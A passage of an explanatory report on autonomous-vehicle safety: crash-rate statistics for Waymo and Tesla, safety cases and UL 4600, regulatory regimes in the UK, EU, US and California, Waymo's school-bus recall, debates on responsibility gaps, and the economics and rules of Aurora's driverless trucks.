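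These intervals account for chance in Waymo's count but not for errors in the benchmark. If the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, human drivers would have had only 29 serious crashes, and the latest interval would start at about 70 percent. The Poisson model also assumes that crashes are independent, which a common-cause failure would violate. Such a failure could happen even in a fleet whose past record looks excellent.

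After n miles with no event, a shortcut called the rule of three lets one be 95 percent confident that the event's rate is below 3/n per mile. The rule works because, if an event happens at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without it is e^(−rn), which drops to 5 percent when rn is about 3.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this problem famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes were killing Americans at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

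Waymo has driven nearly that distance, but it has not passed the test, which requires a record with no deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Level 4 vehicles in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. In January 2025, however, a speeding driver in San Francisco crashed into stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The test ignores fault, so it counts this death even though the Waymo was not to blame.

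The rule still applies to the 50 million miles before 2025, where it gives an upper limit of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 2.2 per 100 million, so over the same distance as Waymo they would have had about one on average, and none about a third of the time. Waymo's clean record before 2025 is therefore almost no evidence of whether it prevents deaths.

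At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. The large reduction in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't report deaths separately.

Tesla has much further to go in showing that its cars are safe. Even if its million claimed miles were all driverless and free of injury crashes, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 injury crashes per million miles, just below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.25 for Austin.

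### New cities, new software, freeways and trucks

A company that enters a new city has to gather evidence there almost from scratch. In the IIHS study, Waymo crashed slightly more often than human drivers in Austin, but it had only two crashes in about half a million miles. By June 2026 it had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes by March, compared with an expected 1.2 for human drivers. Human drivers would also have had none about 30 percent of the time, so Waymo's significant reductions in injury and airbag crashes are more informative. None of these cities gets much snow, so the record doesn't show how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

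New software raises a similar problem, because Waymo's totals combine all the versions it has used and can hide changes in the crash rate. In Los Angeles, the published rates imply about 8 airbag crashes in the first 38 million miles and another 11 in the next 29 million. The rate rose from about 0.21 to 0.38 per million miles. That rise could easily be chance, but the combined rate of 0.28 doesn't show it.

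How quickly Waymo could detect a bad update depends on the kind of crash. The fleet drives four million miles a week. If an update made every car only as safe as an average human driver, the fleet would have about 15 injury crashes a week instead of three, and the company should notice within days. The fleet would have less than one serious crash a week, so by the rule of three, Waymo would need about three and a half weeks without any to rule out such a decline.

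Freeways are a larger gap in the evidence. Waymo has driven few freeway miles, so its benchmark covers only surface streets, and almost none of this evidence applies to the 300-mile trip from San Antonio to McKinney. Nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo has avoided would have happened at intersections, which freeways don't have. Its improvement is much smaller in front-to-rear collisions, which happen on both kinds of road. The freeway closures also exposed a fault that occurs in conditions the benchmark leaves out.

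There is far less evidence for trucks. Aurora's driverless trucks had passed 100,000 miles by October 2025. If a truck company reached 500,000 miles without a serious crash, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 6 serious crashes per million miles, nearly 30 times Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 for cars on city streets. That benchmark is a poor guide to heavy trucks on interstates, but it gives a sense of scale. At that rate, average human drivers would also have about a 90 percent chance of covering 500,000 miles without a serious crash. The company would need about 14 million miles without one to show with 95 percent confidence that its trucks did better than the benchmark.

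## Approval, recall and responsibility without a driver

A truck company needs permission to run trucks without drivers before it can drive 14 million miles that way to prove them safe. The approver therefore has to rely on other evidence, and needs a way to withdraw permission when a vehicle does something its engineers didn't expect. On an ordinary trip, the driver does part of this safety work by noticing traffic cones and braking. Without a driver, engineers, company committees and regulators have to do it before or after the trip.

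Their main document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### A safety case for closed freeway lanes

The claim "the vehicle handles closed freeway lanes" is too vague to test, because "handles" could mean that the car never enters a closed lane or only that it hits nobody once it is there. The version in the table is specific enough for an engineer to argue for and a critic to attack.

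| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the freeways in its operating domain, the car stays out of closed lanes. If it does enter one, it slows down and gets out without endangering anyone. |
| Argument | The car receives lists of planned closures, recognises unplanned ones, gives a closure priority over lesser hazards, and slows down if it may be inside one. Together these are enough. |
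| Evidence | Closures staged on a test track, recorded closures replayed in simulation, and freeway driving with a specialist at the wheel |
| Assumption | The closures in the tests resemble the ones on the road. |
| Observation that would defeat it | A car detects the cones and drives between them anyway. |

If the test cars pass 300 closures without entering one, the company can be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 100. But a fleet that passes 1,000 closures a week could still enter almost ten of them. The company would have to say how many incursions are acceptable, which it could avoid doing when its claim was vague.

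This case is invented, but its four-part argument follows the remedy that Waymo described to NHTSA after its freeway recall in June 2026. The incursions that autumn would have refuted the argument. Waymo's reply that nobody was hurt wouldn't change this, because the claim was about staying out of the lane.

### What makes a safety case worth reading

A company that writes its own safety case has an incentive to look for evidence in its favour. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 partly to counter this. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that the approach keeps the older structure of claims, arguments and evidence, and adds side claims and defeaters. Side claims justify a step in the reasoning, such as the assumption above that test closures resemble real ones. Defeaters are reasons to think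 the argument is wrong. The company has to look for them and either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The aim is to examine the case so well that no credible new information would overturn it.

That is a very high standard for a car on a public road, and Chen and colleagues doubt that the method currently meets it. The method has no standard way of breaking a large claim into smaller ones, so nobody can easily tell whether a hazard is missing. They propose a template that covers people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment at each stage, from development through testing to operation. One of the researchers works for Wayve, a British company that develops driving software. The template should catch omissions caused by haste, but it probably wouldn't have prompted anyone to ask what a car does when passing traffic hides a police officer who has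 told it to stop.

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, deals more with what a safety case must cover than with the logic of its argument. It requires a safety case and gives long lists of topics that the company must address or justify leaving out, including maintenance, road users who break the rules, and the vehicle's behaviour after a fault. It also requires measurements that show when a claim has stopped being true in service. For closed lanes, the obvious measurement is a count of incursions. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and doesn't tell engineers how to build the vehicle.

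Neither approach does much to stop people from quoting only the top claim. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety case for SimLingo, experimental driving software that also takes instructions in ordinary language. The top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use, but the case attaches conditions, one of which is that SimLingo drives in a simulator. Without that condition, the claim would go far beyond its evidence.

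UL 4600 asks for an independent assessor, who may work for the same company as long as the people building the vehicle don't control the assessment. An outside assessor would be more convincing, though the company would usually still choose and pay that person. A regulator can reject a bad safety case, but it depends heavily on the company's data and may have few engineers able to question that data.

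After every software release, part of the safety case has to be checked again, and not necessarily the part that covers what the engineers changed. Waymo's cars had long had features to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features began to cause problems only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on past its stop arm. Any earlier tests of the bus feature were no longer good evidence of how it would behave in the new software.

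UL 4600 requires a company to work out which claims in its safety case a change affects, and to update the case. That is a lot of work for a company that releases software every few weeks, and Chen and colleagues point out that people still do most of it by hand.

### Three ways to control entry to the road

The UK and the EU require driverless vehicles to be approved before they are deployed. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, which most crash statistics use for comparison. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and implement the whole Act in the second half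 of 2027.

In the EU, an authority in one member state approves a type of vehicle and the others recognise the approval. A 2022 regulation extended this system to fully automated vehicles, initially up to 1,500 of each type a year. The authority tests the vehicle and audits how the manufacturer manages safety, and member states decide where the vehicle may run. United Nations rules, which the EU and the UK both apply, have covered Level 3 driving on motorways since 2021. A wider UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. If adopted, it would take effect around the start of 2027.

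US federal law has no pre-approval step. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it doesn't pre-approve new technologies (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). The standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and none tests how an ADS behaves at a bus stop. If a vehicle has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall it, and NHTSA can investigate and eventually order a recall. Congress has debated a national law on automated vehicles for years. In mid-2026, the law firm blog Inside Global Tech still described "legislative momentum" in *Product Safety, Investigations, and Recalls*, and self-certification with recall appears to have remained the federal system at the end of the year.

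California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced permit rules, adopted on 28 April, under which a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to offer a commercial service. The company must submit a safety case and complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy autonomous trucks, which the state previously banned. In June 2026, 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver and six to test without one, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Robotaxi companies still need separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements did not change under the new rules, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty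 Deployment* (2026).

The test miles can expose a very poor system but provide little evidence of how safe a decent one is. By Waymo's human benchmark, average drivers would have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so they would have a better than 80 percent chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. Approval therefore has to depend mostly on the safety case.

| System | Before driverless service | If something goes wrong | Position in late 2026 |
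|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Government authorises the vehicle and licenses the operator | Fines, new conditions, suspension or withdrawal | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| EU | An authority approves the vehicle type; member states decide where it runs | Recall or withdrawal of approval | In force since 2022, at first for small numbers |
| US federal | Manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | Investigation and recall | In force, with no approval step |
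| California | Permits in stages, test miles and a safety case | Limits on vehicles, roads, hours, speed or weather; suspension | Adopted in April 2026, with some parts phased in |

California's main innovation is to let its DMV restrict a driverless service after issuing a permit. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, the department didn't want to take them all off the road, so it had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. It can now impose such a limit itself, or require a test driver in the car under certain conditions. The November 2026 ban on Waymo using state freeways was a restriction of this kind. According to CBS News, it followed an earlier restriction and earlier fixes that hadn't worked. Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*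 that Waymo kept driving as normal on the state's other roads. A regulator is more likely to act early if it can do so without shutting down a whole service.

The traffic tickets look weaker. Police in California can now give a company a notice of noncompliance when its car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no set penalty. The officer leaves it in the car, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer thought somebody could have been hurt. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so it depends on companies to report their own offences. The Assembly's analysts could not tell what the DMV would do with the reports.

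Philip Koopman, an engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but that keeping score might be enough to motivate it. He said that what matters is what happens next. That seems right, and the score is only useful if someone other than the company keeps it.

Approval beforehand has the advantage of stopping unsafe vehicles before they reach the road. But it would not by itself have stopped the school-bus fault, which was introduced by an update after the cars had been carrying passengers for years. An approving authority has to check the updates too, or check how the company checks them, and from then on it has much the same problem as NHTSA.

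### The school-bus recall

School buses are a fair test of vehicle recalls because everybody agreed on the rule. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out.

The federal investigation began with a Waymo in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's later letter to the company, the car came out of a side street, passed the arm that swings out from the front of a school bus, close to children who were getting off, and turned left around the bus. NHTSA said only that such driving "may increase the risk" of a crash. The table shows what followed.

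| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release that brought out the fault |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then passes it |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo committee decides on an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 20 November | Austin's school district asks Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children board and leave buses |
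| 1 December | Waymo receives its 20th citation of the school year in Austin |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 12 and 14 January and 25 March 2026 | More Waymos pass stopped school buses in Austin |
| Early November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

Recall rules were written for cars with thousands of owners, who need a letter telling them to visit a dealer. Waymo owns its cars and had finished updating them two weeks before it decided to recall them, so the recall repaired nothing. It did create a public record of the fault, its cause and the promised remedy, and NHTSA could later check the cars against that record.

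Waymo kept driving during the eight weeks between the first known case and the repair. The school district had asked it to stop only during the hours when buses were picking up or dropping off children. Waymo refused, a district spokesman said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). On 24 November a NHTSA official, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company whether it had stopped at those times or planned to, but did not order it to stop. To force a recall, the agency must give the manufacturer a chance to respond and then make a formal finding, which is far too slow for a problem that recurs on weekday mornings.

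Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stand down when it has proof that its cars are breaking the law. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Waymo answered its critics by citing its overall crash record. Its Safety Board also looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, and on 12 January five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo. That comparison is relevant to how dangerous the fault was, but it is a poor reason to refuse an inexpensive precaution such as limiting the hours of operation. Five months later, California included the power to impose that limit among those it gave its DMV.

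The more serious problem with the recall is that it seems to have dealt with only one of the reasons the cars were passing school buses. It covered cars that drove on because they had calculated that they were blocking the bus, and Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour. But Austin had documented 19 violations by 20 November and Atlanta six, though some of these may never have led to a citation. The Atlanta reports also went back to May, three months before the release that Waymo blamed.

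The case of 12 January supports this. The car drove on because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. Waymo's update stops a car from taking into account whether it is blocking a bus, so it could have worked exactly as described and still not prevented this violation. A safety case would have made a broader claim, that the car stays stopped for a school bus until the signals are off, and the December citation would have counted against that claim whatever the cause.

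NHTSA opened the query, which covers 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

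Both statements can be true. At the previous autumn's rate of more than one citation a school week, Waymo would have received over 20 in Austin between April and early November. Receiving none is good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show that the November update was the cause. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* dates a violation to 25 March, four months after that update, so the improvement presumably came from later work. It also came after much of a school year in which the defeaters were, in effect, being found by exposing children to risk.

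### Who answers for a crash

People mix up three kinds of responsibility after a crash. Somebody is causally responsible if what they did, or failed to do, helped cause it. They are morally responsible if they deserve blame for it. They are legally responsible if a court or regulator can make them pay, change something or go to prison.

A company can cause a crash and be legally liable for it without being to blame. If a tyre bursts near Waco because of a flaw that no inspection could have found, the factory caused the crash and may have to pay for it under product liability law, but nobody there did anything wrong. When people complain that nobody is responsible for what a driverless car does, the serious version of the complaint is about blame, because they usually can't mean that nobody caused it, and somebody can nearly always be held legally liable.

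The philosopher Andreas Matthias made it in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour and control it.
2. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine can do this, because the machine follows rules that people wrote.
3. A machine that learns follows rules it has picked up from experience. Nobody wrote them, and often nobody can read them.
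4. So the maker and the operator sometimes can't predict or control what a learning machine does.
5. The machine can't bear the responsibility itself. (Matthias more or less takes this for granted.)
6. So for some of the harm that learning machines do, nobody can fairly be held responsible.

The argument is nearly valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The first premise is the weakest. A builder who stacks loose bricks on a windy roof can't predict which brick will fall or whom it will hit, but we still blame the builder for taking a foolish risk. Engineers who release driving software know that some version will do something they didn't foresee. They can be at fault for how they looked for such errors and for what they did when they found one.

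The third premise fits some machines better than others. Matthias was especially interested in machines that keep learning while in use, but Waymo distributes its software in releases, which its engineers can test beforehand and trace faults to afterwards. They failed to predict what the August release would do near a school bus, but found the cause within about a month of the first known case. If there was ever a responsibility gap, it was in September. From October the company knew what its cars were doing, and keeping them on the road was an ordinary human decision.

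Some of the responsibility gap remains. A company might test thoroughly, respond quickly to every warning, and still kill someone through an error that no reasonable person would have found, leaving nobody to blame. Few people would think this is unique to learning machines, since a flawed tyre can create the same problem. But a driverless fleet will cause such deaths where people are used to having a driver to blame.

 

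### The reply from meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that people can control a system without predicting each movement or keeping a hand near the brake. On their account, a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions.

The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the facts that make those reasons apply. A car meets this condition around school buses if it stops because children may be crossing, stays stopped as long as they may be, and would behave differently if they weren't.

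The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using it who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects.

Meaningful human control is a looser idea than human oversight. Nobody oversees a driverless car in the last second before a collision, but the car could still be under meaningful human control if its braking responds to the right reasons and somebody who understands the car has accepted responsibility for it.

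The looseness is also the main worry. Tracking depends on whose reasons count, and a passenger in a hurry, a company that wants short trips and a parent at the bus stop have different reasons. A company could also claim to satisfy tracing by naming someone chief safety officer, but the condition is meaningful only if that person understands the system and has the power to stop it.

### A crash after wrong advice

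Nobody was hurt on East Oltorf Street. But suppose a child had walked out in front of the bus as the Waymo passed it, and the car had braked too late.

Several people would be causally responsible. The agent gave the wrong answer, but engineers had built a car that couldn't read the signals itself and would act on a single answer from a fallible agent. Managers had decided how to train agents and which images to show them.

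Matthias's argument hardly applies here. The car reported its uncertainty and a human agent told it what to do, so it wasn't acting on an obscure rule it had learned by itself. If there is a responsibility gap, it concerns the earlier question of why the software couldn't recognise flashing lights and an extended stop arm. The greater danger is that everyone will blame the agent, who would then be in the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

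The two conditions of meaningful human control better explain what went wrong. The tracking condition was met while the car was waiting, because it had stopped for the right reason. It failed once the agent answered "No", because the car then responded to that answer instead of to the fact that mattered, which was that the stop arms were still out.

Tracing is harder to judge. The agent may have known that the answer would move the car. But the companies have assured a senator that their vehicles won't follow dangerous advice, and an agent who believed this might reasonably have expected the car to catch a mistake. If so, the agent didn't understand what the system could do, and someone else must meet the tracing condition, probably whoever decided that one answer was enough. Remote staff deserve less of the blame the more their company reassures them about the car's own checks.

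Yu and colleagues' work suggests that a safety case should have argued separately, as they do, that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts suitable ones, because a car that refused every instruction would be safe from bad ones but useless. At a stopped school bus, an engineer might require two agents to agree before the car moves, or have the car wait until the bus leaves. Both would delay traffic a little.

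Texas law would not require a court to decide who deserves the blame. For traffic offences, the state treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, so a citation goes to Waymo. The child's family could sue Waymo over the design of the car. They could also sue over the agent's carelessness, for which an employer normally has to pay, although if a contractor employed the agent, the lawyers would argue about which company counted as the employer.

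### Assigning the duties in advance

Britain and Germany have tried to settle more of this before a crash happens.

The UK's Act divides responsibility between two bodies. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. When nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must also be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. One company can hold both roles. The regulator can fine either body or withdraw its permission, and it is a crime to give false safety information or withhold information that the rules require. This offence would have been relevant to the claims that Cruise withheld part of its crash video.

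Under a 2018 Act in Britain, the insurer of a vehicle that was driving itself pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The injured person doesn't have to work out which organisation failed.

Germany's 2021 law gives duties to a technical supervisor, who must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres remotely. The supervisor must also assess the vehicle's warnings and contact the passengers if it enters a minimal risk condition, but doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time. The vehicle's keeper must maintain it and arrange the supervision, and is liable for injuries even when not at fault. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor.

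German law also requires the vehicle to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must put itself in a minimal risk condition. In the hypothetical crash, the manufacturer's design would therefore be an issue from the start, alongside the supervisor's mistake.

California's April rules are more limited. Remote assistants must have training and a driving licence, and must be able to immobilise the vehicle. The DMV has confirmed that a foreign licence is enough, an arrangement Senator Markey objects to. The rules limit working hours for remote drivers of heavy trucks, but not for remote drivers of cars.

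In Britain, the regulator would deal mainly with the operator that trained and equipped the agent in the invented crash. In Germany, the agent would have personal legal duties and might have broken one, although the insurance would cover most of the cost. Giving these duties to a named person makes it more likely that somebody takes the job seriously, but it is fair only if that person also gets clear images, enough time and the authority to leave the car where it is.

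## The case for and against driverless long-distance travel

Long-distance freight is the strongest case for removing the driver, because a trailer full of berries has to wait while its driver sleeps. In a private car, the driver usually wanted to make the trip anyway and isn't paid. Automating the driving may make private journeys safer and easier, but it also gives people a reason to travel more.

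### Why freight comes first

Long drives tire people, so the law makes truckers stop and rest, and their pay is a large part of the cost of moving a load. If an automated driving system (ADS) can manage freeways, the same truck could carry more freight for less money, without a tired person at the wheel. An ADS should be able to manage freeways before city centres, because freeways have no crossroads and hardly any pedestrians.

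In the federal *Large Truck Crash Causation Study*, which examined serious crashes between 2001 and 2003, investigators judged that 13 percent of the truck drivers involved had been fatigued. The figure is old, but it suggests that eliminating fatigue alone would prevent only a modest share of crashes. Drivers' wages and benefits make up around 40 percent of trucking's cost per mile, according to the American Transportation Research Institute, the industry's research body.

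Freeway traffic is more orderly, but it is also faster, and Waymo lost its access to California's freeways because its cars drove into closed lanes. Trucks also have to leave the freeway somewhere. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) mentions seven miles that its trucks drive to and from the highway in Houston. A carrier could keep its driverless trucks off local streets by building depots beside the freeway, where human drivers would take over the trailers, but it would have to pay for the depots and for the time each swap takes.

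### A thousand miles with and without a driver

At an average of 60 mph, a truck takes 16 hours and 40 minutes of driving to cover the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix. Federal hours-of-service rules limit drivers to 11 hours at the wheel before a ten-hour rest. Drivers must also fit those hours into a 14-hour working day and take a 30-minute break after eight hours of driving. Even fireworks carriers, which get relief from part of the 14-hour rule around Independence Day, must keep to the 11-hour limit, according to Land Line's *Boom goes the fireworks exemptions*.

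| Stage | Lone driver | Driverless truck |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to mile 480 | 8 h | 8 h |
| Compulsory break | 30 min | None |
| Drive to mile 660 | 3 h | 3 h |
| Compulsory rest | 10 h | None |
| Drive to mile 1,000 | 5 h 40 min | 5 h 40 min |
| Total | 27 h 10 min | 16 h 40 min |

The driverless truck arrives ten and a half hours earlier, a saving of 39 percent. Aurora's claim that it can cut transit times nearly in half slightly overstates the saving for this trip, but it would be fair for a 700-mile trip, where a lone driver has to rest for ten hours before covering the last 40 miles.

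On shorter trips the advantage almost disappears. Aurora's 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso takes ten hours at 60 mph, so a fresh driver can legally finish it in a day, and the driverless truck saves only the half-hour break. But a traffic jam or a long wait at the loading dock can easily use up the driver's spare hour. Trucking Dive (2025) reported that Aurora says the route is hard to staff and hard for a driver to complete in one day.

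Two drivers taking turns can cover 1,000 miles in about 17 hours, because one sleeps while the other drives. Carriers already use such teams for urgent loads. Compared with a team, a driverless truck saves two people's wages but hardly any time.

Aurora also expects a driverless truck to make eight trips a week on the Phoenix route, compared with three for a truck with a human driver, according to VnExpress. Eight trips would take 133 of the week's 168 hours, leaving a little over four hours per trip for loading, fuelling, inspections and repairs. This is possible only if a load is always waiting and the weather stays within the operating domain.

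The company forecasts weekly revenue of $16,400 for the driverless truck, nearly three times as much as for the conventional one, and a profit margin of about 10 percent instead of 3. The weekly profit would be $1,640, less than the $2,050 in revenue from a single trip. Losing two trips to a storm could wipe out most of that profit, because the truck and its sensors cost money even when parked. These forecasts come from a company that wants carriers to buy its service, and few trucks have run in a way that could test them.

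### Aurora's trucks and targets

Aurora had logged more than 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026, according to its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026). FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* (2025) reports that the company planned a new fleet, based on a truck made by International, to run without the observer that a partner had requested.

The company's plans are much larger than its fleet.

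| Date | Driverless trucks | Target |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 5 | 10 by the end of 2025, hundreds by the end of 2026 |
| February 2026 | Not stated | More than 200 by the end of 2026 |
| October 2026 | About 20 | 200 by the end of 2026, 30,000 by 2030 |

Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) reported that chief executive Chris Urmson gave analysts the first of these forecasts. The October 2026 count comes from Hayek's *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks* (2026). Land Line puts the driverless fleet at 109 as early as April, but that number probably includes trucks that still had someone at the wheel.

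Aurora is unlikely to have reached 200 trucks by the end of the year. In late October it had just over 20 new trucks ready to join the fleet and expected its production partner to build 20 a week from early December, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* (2026). The trucks in service, the new ones and a full December's output add up to only about 130. November's production would have to supply the rest, but late parts and quality checks had slowed assembly, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026).

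The 2030 target is 150 times larger again and depends on customers who have not fully committed. Land Line reported that Charger Logistics had agreed to own and operate 500 of the trucks, but *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), a German investors' profile of the company, describes the deal as a non-binding letter of intent. Aurora lost $234 million on revenue of $3 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026).

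Its competitors still have to take the same step. Kodiak, which also develops driverless trucks, has delivered more than 1,300 loads for IKEA with a safety observer on board. In October 2026 it said it was months away from making deliveries for IKEA with an empty cab, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026).

### The trucker's other jobs

Truckers do a lot of work that J3016 doesn't count as driving. A company that removes the driver has to find someone or something else to do it.

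| Task | Truck with a driver | Driverless truck |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the truck | Driver | Trained staff at the depot |
| Securing the load | Driver checks it before and during the trip | Loading staff; nobody can tighten a strap on the way |
| Fuel and weigh stations | Driver | Depot staff fuel it; ADS learning to use truck stops and weigh stations |
| Warning traffic after a stop | Driver puts out triangles | Flashing beacons on the cab |
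| Dealing with police | Driver | Remote staff, by phone |
| Protecting the cargo | Driver, partly by being there | Locks, cameras and remote staff who can call the police |

Aurora said in May that it had recently begun testing weigh-station stops and truck-stop fuelling under supervision. A truck that can't refuel on the way is limited to the range of its tank or to routes with a staffed depot, so refuelling matters a good deal for trips across several states.

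Driverless trucks are harder to use for cargo that must be checked during the trip. Federal rules require drivers to check the load within the first 50 miles and again every 150 miles or three hours, whichever comes first, but exempt sealed trailers that the driver is not allowed to open. Driverless trucks therefore suit sealed trailers of groceries much better than steel pipes strapped to a flatbed, at least until a sensor can detect a loose strap and someone is close enough to tighten it.

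Thieves also have nobody to threaten when the cab is empty, which is safer for the person who would have been driving but perhaps not for the cargo.

### The warning-beacon exemption

Lawyers spent three years on one of these tasks, placing warning devices around a stopped truck. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for any reason other than ordinary traffic, the driver has ten minutes to put out three devices, usually reflective triangles. On a two-way road, one goes about ten feet from the truck on the traffic side, one 100 feet behind it and one 100 feet ahead. On a divided highway, where traffic approaches only from behind, the two farther devices go 100 and 200 feet behind the truck.

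Aurora and Waymo, which then had a trucking program, asked in 2023 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking, refused in December 2024. The request was broad enough to include "any configuration of similar effectiveness", and the agency said the proposal lacked the monitoring needed to keep highways safe (FMCSA, 2024).

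Aurora sued, then dropped the case after FMCSA granted a three-month waiver in October 2025. FMCSA's *Cover Letter to Aurora Operations Inc* (2026) granted another three months in April and let other carriers use the same waiver if they notified the agency first. That month, Aurora also applied for five years of relief, and the agency asked for public comment in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026).

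The five-year exemption took effect on 7 October 2026. It covers any carrier that runs Level 4 trucks and notifies the agency beforehand. The beacons must come on within five minutes of a stop, according to *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026). Carriers must also file annual reports and, within five days, report any crash that happens while the beacons are on or should have been. These conditions partly meet the agency's 2024 objection.

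More than 400 people and organisations had commented on the application. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, asked what use a beacon would be if the truck was on its side or its lights had failed. In its notice, quoted in Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026), the agency replied that triangles fall over too, and that drivers misplace them or are too badly hurt to put them out. It said it had "no data suggesting" that beacons would fail more often.

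This is a fair answer about how often each device fails, but a weak reason for approval. The agency also had to judge whether beacons would probably be at least as safe, and a lack of evidence that they are worse doesn't show that they would be. The crash reports should eventually provide better evidence, but only if enough trucks break down for a difference to appear.

OOIDA's better objection concerns bends and hills. A driver travelling at 65 miles per hour passes a triangle 200 feet behind a truck about two seconds before reaching the truck. On a straight road, a bright beacon gives far more warning, and gives it within five minutes rather than ten. Around a bend or over a hill, however, the beacon is hidden until the truck itself comes into view. In such places, the triangle rule lets a trucker place a triangle up to 500 feet back, where approaching drivers will see it, but a beacon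 mounted on the cab can't be moved.

However, the trucker has to walk along the edge of a freeway to do this. Aurora told Reuters that beacons improve safety without putting anyone in danger, Hayek reported. A company could solve much of the remaining problem by programming its trucks not to stop just beyond a bend or the top of a hill if they can roll a little further.

In September 2026 a van driver, Kostas Giannoulias, asked a federal appeals court to halt the earlier waivers because he hauls freight on roads that Aurora's trucks use. The agency called the danger to him speculative. On 5 October the court declined to suspend the waivers while it considered the case, and the same day he asked it to reconsider.

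### Weight and missing miles

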